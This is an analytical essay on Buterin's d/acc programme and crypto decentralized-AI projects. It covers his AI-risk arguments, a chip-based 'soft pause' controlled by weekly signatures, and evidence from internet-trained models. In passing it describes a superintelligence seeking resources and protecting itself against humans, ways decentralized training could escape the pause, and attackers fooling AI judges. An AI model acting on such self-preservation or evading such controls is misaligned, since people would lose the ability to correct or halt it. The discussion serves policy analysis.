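# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and the claims of crypto projects to build decentralized AI

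## What d/acc is and what "decentralized AI" can mean

d/acc is a programme for steering technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023. Its advice is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, and to do it in ways that spread power instead of gathering it. The name plays on e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", whose followers want technological progress, AI included, to go faster and see no need to select its direction. "Decentralized AI" is a looser phrase. Crypto projects such as Bittensor and Gensyn stand for one version of it: networks of independent computer owners, who earn digital tokens for their work, could build the AI that now comes from a handful of companies. It is easy to take d/acc and decentralized AI for a single cause. Buterin does not.

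*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), the essay that launched d/acc, was a reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who a month earlier had published a manifesto for more technology and for markets as the way to get it. At the time, e/acc was gaining followers. Ten days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's board had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him after employees threatened mass resignation. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thought the cost of delaying technology by even a decade "incredibly high". But he held that "not just magnitude but also direction matters", and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restore it. He also drew a lesson from the OpenAI affair against the opposite camp, arguing that plans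 to save the world too often give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and rely on the hope that the group will use it well.

So d/acc had two opponents from the start. The scientist Michael Nielsen recognized this immediately, and in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) he described a stance that joins ideas people usually see as in tension. The dispute with e/acc has continued. *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, a16z, records Buterin debating Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's best-known founder.

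In the 2023 essay, Buterin let the "d" stand for several words, with defence first. A little over a year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) settled on "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Acceleration" means building things faster. "Differential" means moving some technologies ahead of others, and "defensive" means that these are the ones that shift the balance between attack and defence toward defence. "Decentralized and democratic" means doing this without handing more power to a central authority.

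### Why defence and freedom go together

Buterin's case for joining these conditions is partly historical. Switzerland leaves great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he says many locals do not know who the president is. He credits the country's survival with such a weak central government to shrewd politics and mountains. He makes a similar point about Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia where, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, stateless peoples stayed out of reach of the kingdoms below. His opposite case is the Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride for weeks without meeting an obstacle. He thinks that when attack is easy, the likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

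A few places that fit the theory don't prove much, and the Middle Ages fit it poorly. Castles were excellent defences, but the lords inside gained the most from them. Buterin acknowledged this in 2025, when he wrote that he wants defence of the Swiss and Zomian kind and not that of "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A free society therefore needs more than ease of defence, because it also matters who controls the defences.

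His other argument draws on experience with Gitcoin Grants, which divides a pot of money among public-interest projects and favours those with many small donors. Buterin once proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's share, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at deciding whom to punish, which is why even quite democratic organizations leave such decisions to a board. Defensive technology makes some of those decisions unnecessary. Faster vaccines leave less reason to punish people who spread a disease, and giving users good tools for blocking and for spotting scams leaves less reason to fight over censorship.

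The 2023 essay covers four areas of defence:

- Physical defence includes anti-missile systems, but Buterin thinks infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis is the underrated part. Starlink, the satellite internet service, kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- Biological defence would include indoor air clean enough to slow an epidemic before any government needs to issue a mandate.
- Cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as a theft from a digital wallet. One of its tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography with which a person can prove that they are a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen.
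- Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who is attacking whom, misinformation above all. Here Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that shows readers a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

Blockchains fall under cyber defence in this scheme, as a way to keep money and shared records without depending on a company that could change its rules at will. None of the four areas is about building AI models. The list of what crypto can contribute to d/acc in Buterin's 2025 essay doesn't include training AI either. It includes shared values, willing early users, privacy tools, joint work on software security, and new ways to fund public goods.

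The defensive half of d/acc is older than the name. Buterin traces it to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, where writers had argued for "differential technology development", which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. He cites a 2022 exposition by researchers at Oxford. Buterin adds the condition about power. A world government that rushed out vaccines and put every biology laboratory under its own guard might satisfy the older principle but would clearly fail d/acc. Buterin also admits that technologies do not divide neatly into offensive and defensive. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as favouring neither side, and accepts that a technology's role can change with the time horizon.

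### Dropping one part at a time

In the 2025 essay Buterin explained why he wants all the parts by removing them one by one.

Without acceleration, d/acc would be an attempt to protect people by slowing technology or the economy. Buterin objects that growth has done people enormous good. He also thinks a slowdown is unstable in any world that isn't totalitarian, since whoever cheats the most gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation.

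Without the "decentralized and democratic" part of d/acc, defence becomes the job of a central authority, which may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin's examples are from Covid. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and he says that research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic.

Without defence, d/acc becomes what Buterin describes as e/acc, "but decentralized". Some people who hold this view call themselves d/acc and say openly that their focus is "OFFENSE". Many others are more moderate and are excited about "decentralized AI" and similar topics, but in Buterin's view they "put insufficient attention on the 'defensive' aspect". He grants that their approach may prevent a global dictatorship by the particular group they fear, but argues that it does nothing about the underlying problem, which is that where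 attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and never leaving. He adds that spreading AI among many people is not a good answer to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AI.

d/acc is a demanding standard for a crypto project. A network that trained a powerful general-purpose model on a million home computers, with no company in charge, would meet only half of it. Buterin would still want to know whether the model makes defence easier than attack, and knowing who owns the computers doesn't answer that. He still opposes concentration, and his *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues against letting one well-meaning laboratory race ahead of everyone else. But the alternative he offers there, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes it, still pairs public access to models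 with distributed defences.

### Blockchains, tokens and models

Feist (2025), in *The core functionality of blockchains*, reduces a blockchain to a place where people can post entries that anyone can see, in one agreed order, and an interpretation of those entries. When Alice sends Bob coins, she posts a message that everyone who follows the rules reads as a transfer from her to him. Many computers keep copies of the record, so a bank doesn't need to keep it.

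A token is a tradable unit on such a record. AI projects use tokens to pay contributors and often to allocate votes. A holder's stake is the tokens they lock up in a network or delegate to someone else in it, in return for influence and a share of the rewards. More tokens usually mean more influence, so a few members can be very powerful even in a network open to everyone.

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of finding good values for them. To train a language model, for example, a program has the model guess the next word in a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. Researchers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Running a model means using its fixed weights to answer a request, which takes much less computation. A laptop can run a small model that it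 could never have trained. A network whose members answer questions with a model someone else trained has therefore decentralized the running of AI but not the training.

The blockchain itself does very little of this work. The heavy arithmetic runs on ordinary graphics cards, and the chain records who owes what to whom. Other people or programs have to check whether a contributor did the work.

### Five things the phrase can mean

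"Decentralized AI" can refer to at least five properties of a system:

- Distributed training: computers in many places train one model together. This is a fact about geography and networking, and it says nothing about who owns or controls the machines.
- Permissionless entry: anyone who follows the rules can take part, and nobody has to approve them.
- Dispersed control: no single person or small group can change the rules, cut off payments or stop the system.
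- Shared ownership: contributors or the public hold a claim on the model or on its income.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the trained weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Most open-weight models come from a single company that trained them in its own data centres.

A project described as "decentralized AI" may have distributed only its computers. Suppose a company called Harbour trains a language model on graphics cards in four hundred homes across twelve countries. Harbour chose those households and turns others away. Its engineers can change the payment rules overnight or stop the training run. The company keeps all the income and stores the finished weights on its own server.

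Harbour could change any one of these facts without changing the others. If it published the weights, anyone could run the model, but the company alone would still decide what to train next. If it let in every household that installed its software, entry would be permissionless, but Harbour could withdraw that rule the next day. It could also make the households part-owners by giving them tokens with a claim on the income and a vote on the rules. If the founders kept sixty per cent of the tokens, though, they would still have control.

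### AI as player, interface, rules or objective

In January 2024 Buterin wrote about what crypto and AI could do for each other. In the English original, whose opening Crypto Craft's *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* reprints, he says it is easy to find synergies "at a superficial vibe level", for instance that decentralized crypto can balance centralized AI. But when people had asked him over the years for actual applications, he could name only a few. Buterin (2024), in *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications*, sorted the candidates by the role that AI plays in a "game", meaning an arrangement with rules, participants and payoffs, such as a market or a vote.

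AI can be a player in a market. Trading bots have exploited price differences on crypto exchanges for most of a decade, and Buterin expects AI to do well in prediction markets, where participants bet on future events. A market with a 50-dollar subsidy would not interest most humans, but thousands of AIs might make their best guesses. He considers this use the most workable because the rules stay roughly the same and only the participants change.

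AI can also be the interface, for example in a wallet that explains what a transaction will do before the user signs it. Buterin sees great potential here, but warns that if the assistant is open to everyone, scammers can use it in private to refine a fraud until the assistant no longer detects it.

The same danger becomes much worse when AI is part of the rules, as with an "AI judge" that decides who gets paid, and Buterin urges extreme caution here. He argues that if the model is closed, nobody can check how it works, so the system is no better than a centralized one, but if it is open, attackers can download it, find inputs that fool it, and use them on the live system. Cryptography could partly solve this by hiding the model while still proving that it ran correctly. By his figures, the proof multiplies the computation needed for matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's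 work, by less than four, but multiplies that needed for the steps between them by about two hundred. Attackers can also sometimes fool a model they have never seen by practising on a substitute.

Building an AI on a blockchain belongs to the remaining class, where the AI is the objective of the game. People design the whole mechanism to produce and maintain a model that is useful elsewhere. Buterin calls this interesting but long-term. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* reports that he thought a single decentralized AI that other applications could trust would be the hardest thing to get right. His order of preference has stayed roughly the same. In February 2026, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Ethereum, Not Big Tech, Could Power Trustless AI Interactions*, he rejected the suggestion to "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as the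 wrong framing and wrote instead about payments and reputation for AI programs and about models that check a user's transactions.

Buterin gave two reasons for trying the hard version. Users who worry about bias or deception could rely on a model that no single party controls, and such a model could have a natural emergency stop and limits on malicious requests. Both benefits depend on cryptography that keeps the weights hidden from everyone, including the people who run the network. With open weights, by contrast, people can download a model and run it at home, and a blockchain vote can't turn off their copies. A project will therefore have trouble delivering both a model under collective control and one that anyone can download and use.

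Buterin also puts Bittensor in this class, as a lighter variant that uses crypto payments to encourage better AI but omits the full encryption. Without that encryption, it is far easier to build, but the design doesn't include the emergency stop or the limits on requests, and the quality of the result depends on how well the network scores the work it pays for.

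## Buterin's argument about AI and the objections to it

Like the people who want to slow AI down, Buterin fears that it could kill everyone. In the 2023 essay he described AI as a new type of mind that could overtake ours. He argued that almost any goal would give a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and that humans could get in the way of both. He admitted that this is speculation. He rejected putting one trusted body in charge of such a system, and he also doubted the rival plan of letting many AIs compete. He wants AI to develop as a tool closely tied to its human users, while defences improve alongside it.

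### One controller

Some people who worry about superintelligence want a single international consortium to build it on everyone's behalf. Buterin expects that a consortium that succeeded would become a small world government, and he thinks AI would remove the old limits on a government's power. Even despots had limited attention, which he illustrates with the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. They also depended on officials and soldiers, who sometimes refused orders. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that a political elite of 500, or a board of five, could run a country the same way, with a robot army that would not refuse to fire on a crowd.

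He also thinks people don't trust anyone with this job. He ran nine online polls on three platforms, each asking whether people would rather see a particular company, government or multinational body monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them.

Buterin concedes that each poll was small but says the uniform result makes up for it. It does so only partly, because the respondents were people who came across a crypto founder's polls and chose to vote, and polling a similar group nine times doesn't remove its leanings. The polls also offered no option to release the technology to everybody at once. They are decent evidence that Buterin's audience distrusts monopolists, but weak evidence about the public. They provide no evidence that people want decentralized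 AI, since the winning answer was to wait.

The harder objection is about which risk to prioritize. Buterin grants that central control might lower the risk of extinction, but answers that it could raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks extinction is much more likely could accept everything he says about dictatorship and still prefer a single careful controller of AI.

### Many competing AIs

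An alternative is what Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none becomes far stronger than the rest. Supporters of decentralized AI often have something like this in mind. Buterin finds the idea interesting but doubts that the balance would last.

Part of his reason is how self-improving systems might grow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, if two AIs with strengths of 1.1 and 1 both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. If each one's speed of growth is instead proportional to the square of its strength, because a stronger AI is better at improving itself, the leader is eleven times as strong as the weaker one by the time the weaker one has grown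 tenfold. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that multiplies the value of existing computers, after which the discoverer finds all the other improvements first.

His other reason comes from Ethereum, whose operators can choose between several programs, called clients. The community tries to keep any one client below half of the network, because a bug in a dominant client could damage the whole system. The share of the leading client, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. Buterin stresses that this took deliberate, coordinated effort and that the market did not do it by itself. He thinks many markets outside crypto are natural monopolies too.

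Buterin's comparison is useful, but it doesn't prove as much as his argument needs. The effort worked among people who shared an interest in a healthy network and gave up little by switching software, whereas an AI company that gives up its lead may lose its business. The growth argument also has a gap, since it assumes that the leader can keep its discoveries to itself. Critics call some open-weight laboratories "distillation attackers", meaning that they train their models on the answers of stronger ones. If copying is that easy, leads shrink, but nobody knows whether it would still be easy once AIs were doing the research.

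Even a stable balance among AIs would not satisfy Buterin, because they might keep one another in check and still leave humans with nothing to decide. He takes the point from Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent Minds make all the important decisions and people live comfortably as what Buterin calls "pets".

### Tools, and the shortage of time

Buterin's proposed solution is to keep people involved as the AI works. An early example is image software in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture, instead of the artist typing one request and accepting the result. The later steps he describes are virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces, and finally a superintelligence that tightly combines machines and humans. He argues that human feedback at every step leaves the AI fewer chances to pursue a bad plan of its own.

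Buterin's own reasoning counts against this proposal. He dismisses the *Star Trek* future, in which humans command very capable computers, because societies that gave humans a smaller role would outcompete it. A company that insisted on human feedback at every step would face the same pressure from a rival that let its AI run without it. Brain-computer interfaces are supposed to help humans keep up by making them faster, but they would have to arrive in time.

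Buterin found one criticism from AI safety researchers most compelling. They told him that d/acc would be fine if the world had fifty years, but that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. On that timeline, they argued, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and someone also has to slow down the bad ones. In January 2025 Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point, and he set out what he would support if the danger were high and perhaps five years away.

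Buterin was wary of detailed rules. California's SB-1047 bill had covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a top-quality model, by his account, for about $6 million. He also considered armed forces the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from such rules.

His first proposal was therefore legal liability, which doesn't depend on any particular technology. He would start with users, since they decide what an AI does. He would also hold developers and deployers (those who offer AI as a service) liable, because a user may be anonymous or unable to pay. He also suggests holding owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines.

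Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim, an identifiable culprit and a functioning court. The threat of damages does little to deter a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to sue, and Buterin accepts that liability doesn't reach the military. If a network has no central operator, there may also be no developer able to pay. Buterin's principle is that the law may "tax" control, so that people who control what they build owe part of that control to public purposes. A project that had really dispersed control would owe little, which would give projects that only appear decentralized a new reason to maintain that appearance.

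### The soft pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. That means a tenfold to hundredfold reduction at a critical moment, and he thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One way to do it is to register AI hardware and verify its location. He prefers a scheme that relies on cryptographic signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check:

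1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies sign an authorization. At least one of them has no military affiliation.
3. The hardware goes online and checks for all three signatures. With all three it runs for another week, and if even one is missing it stops.
4. The signatures name no device, so the same three unlock every machine. The chip could also demand proof that someone had published them on a blockchain, where everybody can see them.

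The fourth step would leave a government no practical way to pause its rivals' machines while its own army's kept running, since any authorization for the army would restart everyone else's too. Inspectors could inspect machines at random, and Buterin expects the nuisance of the weekly check to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

Control is less dispersed than it may look, because each of the three signers would have a veto. A body that fell under hostile influence could halt the world's data centres by withholding its signature. The signers' power would be limited, though, because they couldn't choose what the machines work on. The scheme also wouldn't affect hardware sold before it began, so governments would need to start it years before an emergency.

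Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. He writes that whatever is possible on a supercomputer today will likely be possible on a laptop in five years. He offers this as a rule of thumb, and it is much more plausible for using a dangerous model than for training one from scratch. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 specialized processors, each a hundred times as fast as a laptop. For a laptop to close that ten-million-fold gap in five years, hardware and methods together would have to improve 25-fold every year. If running the finished model takes eight of those processors, the gap is 800-fold, and an improvement of just under fourfold a year would close it. Even slower progress would only delay the point at which laptops catch up, so Buterin's conclusion that a pause can't be the whole plan would still hold.

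Buterin's pause also conflicts with decentralized AI. It depends on most of the useful computing power being in industrial hardware. Spreading training across many small sites would not be enough to escape the pause, because the chip stops the machine wherever it is. But a network that could train frontier models on home computers would be outside the scheme by design. The better such networks became, the less effective the pause would be, and extending it to cover them would mean putting controls into consumer devices, which Buterin calls dystopian. The conflict matters in practice only if training on home computers can reach the frontier.

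### Whether defence can win

Every part of the plan gives people more time to build defences. Buterin matches three of his four areas of defence to ways an AI might take over the world: hacking our machines, making a plague, or persuading us to trust it or to distrust each other.

But fast progress in AI may favour the attacker. An attacker needs only one weakness and can exploit it the day an AI finds it. A defender has to find the same weakness, fix it, and get the fix installed in hospitals, banks and old phones, which takes time however capable the AI is. A vaccine design also has to go through factories and clinics.

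Events in December 2026 tested this worry in cryptography, the field that d/acc relies on most. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but wanted faster upgrades. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed a quicker move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had "cracked" encryption in general.

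Halvorsen's *Buterin* (2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation now considers BN254 insecure. Many zero-knowledge proofs rely on this mathematical curve, and the foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of payments, to withdraw their money. Halvorsen also quotes Buterin's view that the cryptography of Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, is no longer comfortably safe. In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026), Buterin predicts thinner safety margins rather than a collapse, with longer keys in some systems and slower performance as a result.

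This is a problem for d/acc, though not a fatal one. Blockchains, private credentials and the weekly signatures of the soft pause all assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and AI is now very good at mathematics. A chip with a fixed signature scheme could become useless if that scheme weakened. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders heard first, which helps them, but this happened because a few companies were ahead and chose to tell the government. A programme for spreading power can't count on that. The agencies also didn't name the systems that needed replacing, which left everyone else unsure what to replace.

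The same mathematical skill can help defenders through formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. In 2025, Buterin listed it among the technologies that make much better security possible. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, his measure of progress in 2026, should be able to write many such proofs. These proofs give defenders a lasting advantage, because an attacker cannot exploit memory errors in a program proven to have none. But a proof covers only what is in the description and assumes that the underlying cryptography is secure, so flawless wallet software would not protect anyone's money if the signature scheme failed.

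Neither side has shown where the balance between attack and defense will settle. Verification could make attacks on software much rarer, but the period when old systems are being replaced would remain dangerous, and Buterin's plan depends on that period being short.

### Plan C and open weights

By 2026 Buterin was defending his position on two sides. In April he debated Guillaume Verdon. According to a16z, the subjects were whether anyone can or should steer AI, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source affects who benefits. Buterin had once called d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. He disagrees with e/acc especially about military technology, because he thinks its enthusiasm there depends on trusting that the dominant power will be one of the good guys. In November he made a similar complaint about a writer he has admired since his teens.

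That writer is Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had criticized SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and tell the public why. He wanted to keep open an option he calls Plan C. In Buterin's summary of the plan, companies that care about safety start by racing to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

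In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, both ahead of Plan C. He rejects surrender by the better side when bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace finds these comparisons too favourable to joining the race, and instead compares it to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels do, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an option between racing and quitting, in which a company stops its work on more capable models, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody follows.

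Buterin's objection uses Alexander's earlier idea that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon", because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Plan C is symmetric because any laboratory can decide that it is the responsible one and race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his warning that if several laboratories did this, they would come to see one another as threats. He also doubts that a front-runner could keep control under such pressure, or that companies would share the gains abroad, since their plans focus on their own countries and are unenforceable.

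This is a good argument against trusting a laboratory's opinion of itself, but a weaker answer to Alexander's practical question of what to do if others refuse to stop. Buterin's answer is open weights, widely shared defensive tools, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere because, EconoTimes reports, he thinks published models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and put defensive tools in more hands. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which might better suit people who consider open weights too dangerous. It would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, making it harder for one organization to control the full set.

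Freedom is a strong argument for open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes them as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, but adds that they end gatekeeping and let criminals use the model too. By Buterin's own test, a published model is therefore a fairly symmetric weapon, meaning it helps attackers about as much as defenders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that discoveries like those in cryptography could be far worse if closed American models did not have a large lead. Buterin can reply that a lead also lets its holder attack, though he put only medium confidence in his essay. The disagreement here is over whether millions of defenders with good models would outdo attackers with the same models.

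Another limit of open weights is that they spread the use of AI but not its production. The strongest open-weight models come from large companies, which still decide what to train next and whether to publish it. Bittensor, Gensyn and similar projects say they can spread production too.

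## Whether large models can be trained over the internet

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one set of weights. Usually, each machine holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the training text. After every step, the machines exchange the changes they calculated, average them, and apply the average to every copy. This exchange is quick over the fast cables inside a data centre, but it is the main obstacle to training over home internet connections.

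The research institute Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), worked out how large an obstacle, using a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights (also called parameters). The change to each weight is a 32-bit number, and every machine has to send one full set of changes and receive another. A typical home connection uploads 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps), so one exchange takes:

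2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words, not crypto tokens) in batches of up to 63 million. At one exchange per batch, that makes about 235,000 exchanges. If each took 8 days, training would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange would take less than ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

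### Sending less

One remedy is for the machines to exchange data less often. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change to its copy of the model. In its inventors' tests, exchanging once every 500 steps cut traffic 500-fold compared with exchanging at every step, with a small loss of quality.

Training becomes less efficient as more participants join, because their copies of the model drift apart while training separately. With eight nodes (a node is a participant's machine or cluster), a run needs about 1.5 times as much computation as with one to get the same result. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 nodes. If every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by 1.5, then 10,000 nodes, a little over four such increases, need about 6 times as much as one node. This is a rough guess because it extrapolates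 so far from eight nodes.

Another remedy is to send fewer and coarser numbers. SparseLoCo combines this with DiLoCo's long gaps. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it for the largest model in this section that anyone has trained to completion over the internet. One round went like this:

1. Every participant started from the same weights and trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes.
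2. The participant's software worked out the total change to each weight and added 95% of whatever it had left unsent in earlier rounds.
3. It divided the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block, and rounded each of those to 2 bits. It saved everything it didn't send for the next round.
4. Participants downloaded one another's accepted changes, averaged them, and updated their copies.

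Each number also needs 12 bits to mark its place in the block, since a block has 4,096 (2¹²) places. A block therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896 (64 numbers of 14 bits each), a 146-fold reduction. Exchanging only every 30 steps brings the total reduction to about 4,400-fold. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut 5,000 years to a little over one, not counting the extra downloads when many people take part.

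Both methods still require every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for anything large. The company Pluralis Research splits the model up instead. One machine runs the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next machine, which runs the next few. This arrangement suits larger models better, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips spend relatively less time waiting. Pluralis also found a way to compress the intermediate results up to 100-fold. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers. However, the machines depend on one another constantly, so a slow one can delay the rest.

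Reinforcement learning is the easiest kind of training to distribute over the internet. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the work is writing the answers, and a machine can do that by itself with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes, and the machines writing answers used four times as much computation as those doing the training. But INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so somebody else had already done the stage hardest to distribute. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

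### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training from scratch can work over the internet. Covenant AI trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It used one of Bittensor's subnets, where anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn crypto tokens if an automatic scoring system accepted their work. Training began on 12 September 2025, according to the project's own newsletter, Templar, and finished the following March.

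Lidin and colleagues compared it with two earlier internet-trained models, whose organizers had approved every participant, and with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25. The computation column uses the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, which counts two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the changes to the parameters.

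| Model | Trained | Parameters | Text tokens | Approx. FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
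| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

This is a big improvement on the earlier internet runs, one of which did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B also scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, with little more than half the computation. But LLaMA-2-70B was ahead on five of the seven tests in the comparison. Lidin and colleagues attribute those losses mainly to differences in data and training recipe rather than to training over the internet. That is plausible, but the same differences could explain the wins, since Covenant-72B was trained on newer web text and finished with a selection of higher-quality material. The result shows that training over the internet can produce a respectable model of this size, but not how much the method reduces quality.

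Each participant in the training run needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are chips for data centres. Press accounts often describe the participants wrongly. For example, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) credits the model to "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections". The software accepted work from at most 20 participants per round and averaged 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts the total at perhaps 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model. Buterin's proposed pause would cover these chips because they are data-centre hardware.

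The participants may not have used home internet connections either. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. They give the limits on connection speed as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is too slow for a 70-second exchange. Even after 146-fold compression, each participant had about 2 gigabytes to upload, which would take more than two minutes at 110 megabits per second. Downloading sixteen other people's updates at 500 would take over eight minutes. The times roughly fit if the limits were actually in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. If so, the participants had faster connections than most homes do.

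Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies often don't publish these figures, and the computation used in frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so the real gap at the end of 2026 is probably wider.

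### The trillion-parameter run

The Covenant team left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who posts as Const, rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic and set a much higher target. TAO Daily reports that he wrote on Discord, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." According to BlockEden.xyz, the plan was to do it in about four weeks.

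No trillion-parameter run appears to have taken place. TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reports a finished run at 1 billion parameters and a new one at 3.3 billion. The main result came in August, and dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* gives its size as 8.6 billion parameters ("marketed as 10B"), which is less than 1% of the trillion-parameter target.

With Teutonic, participants also began competing instead of pooling their computers to train one model. Each participant downloads the current best model, called the "king", tries to improve it privately by any method, and submits the result. The submission becomes the new king if it beats the current one by a large enough margin at predicting the next word in the same sample of texts. Between 2 June and 10 August, there were 2,163 of these contests and 203 new kings.

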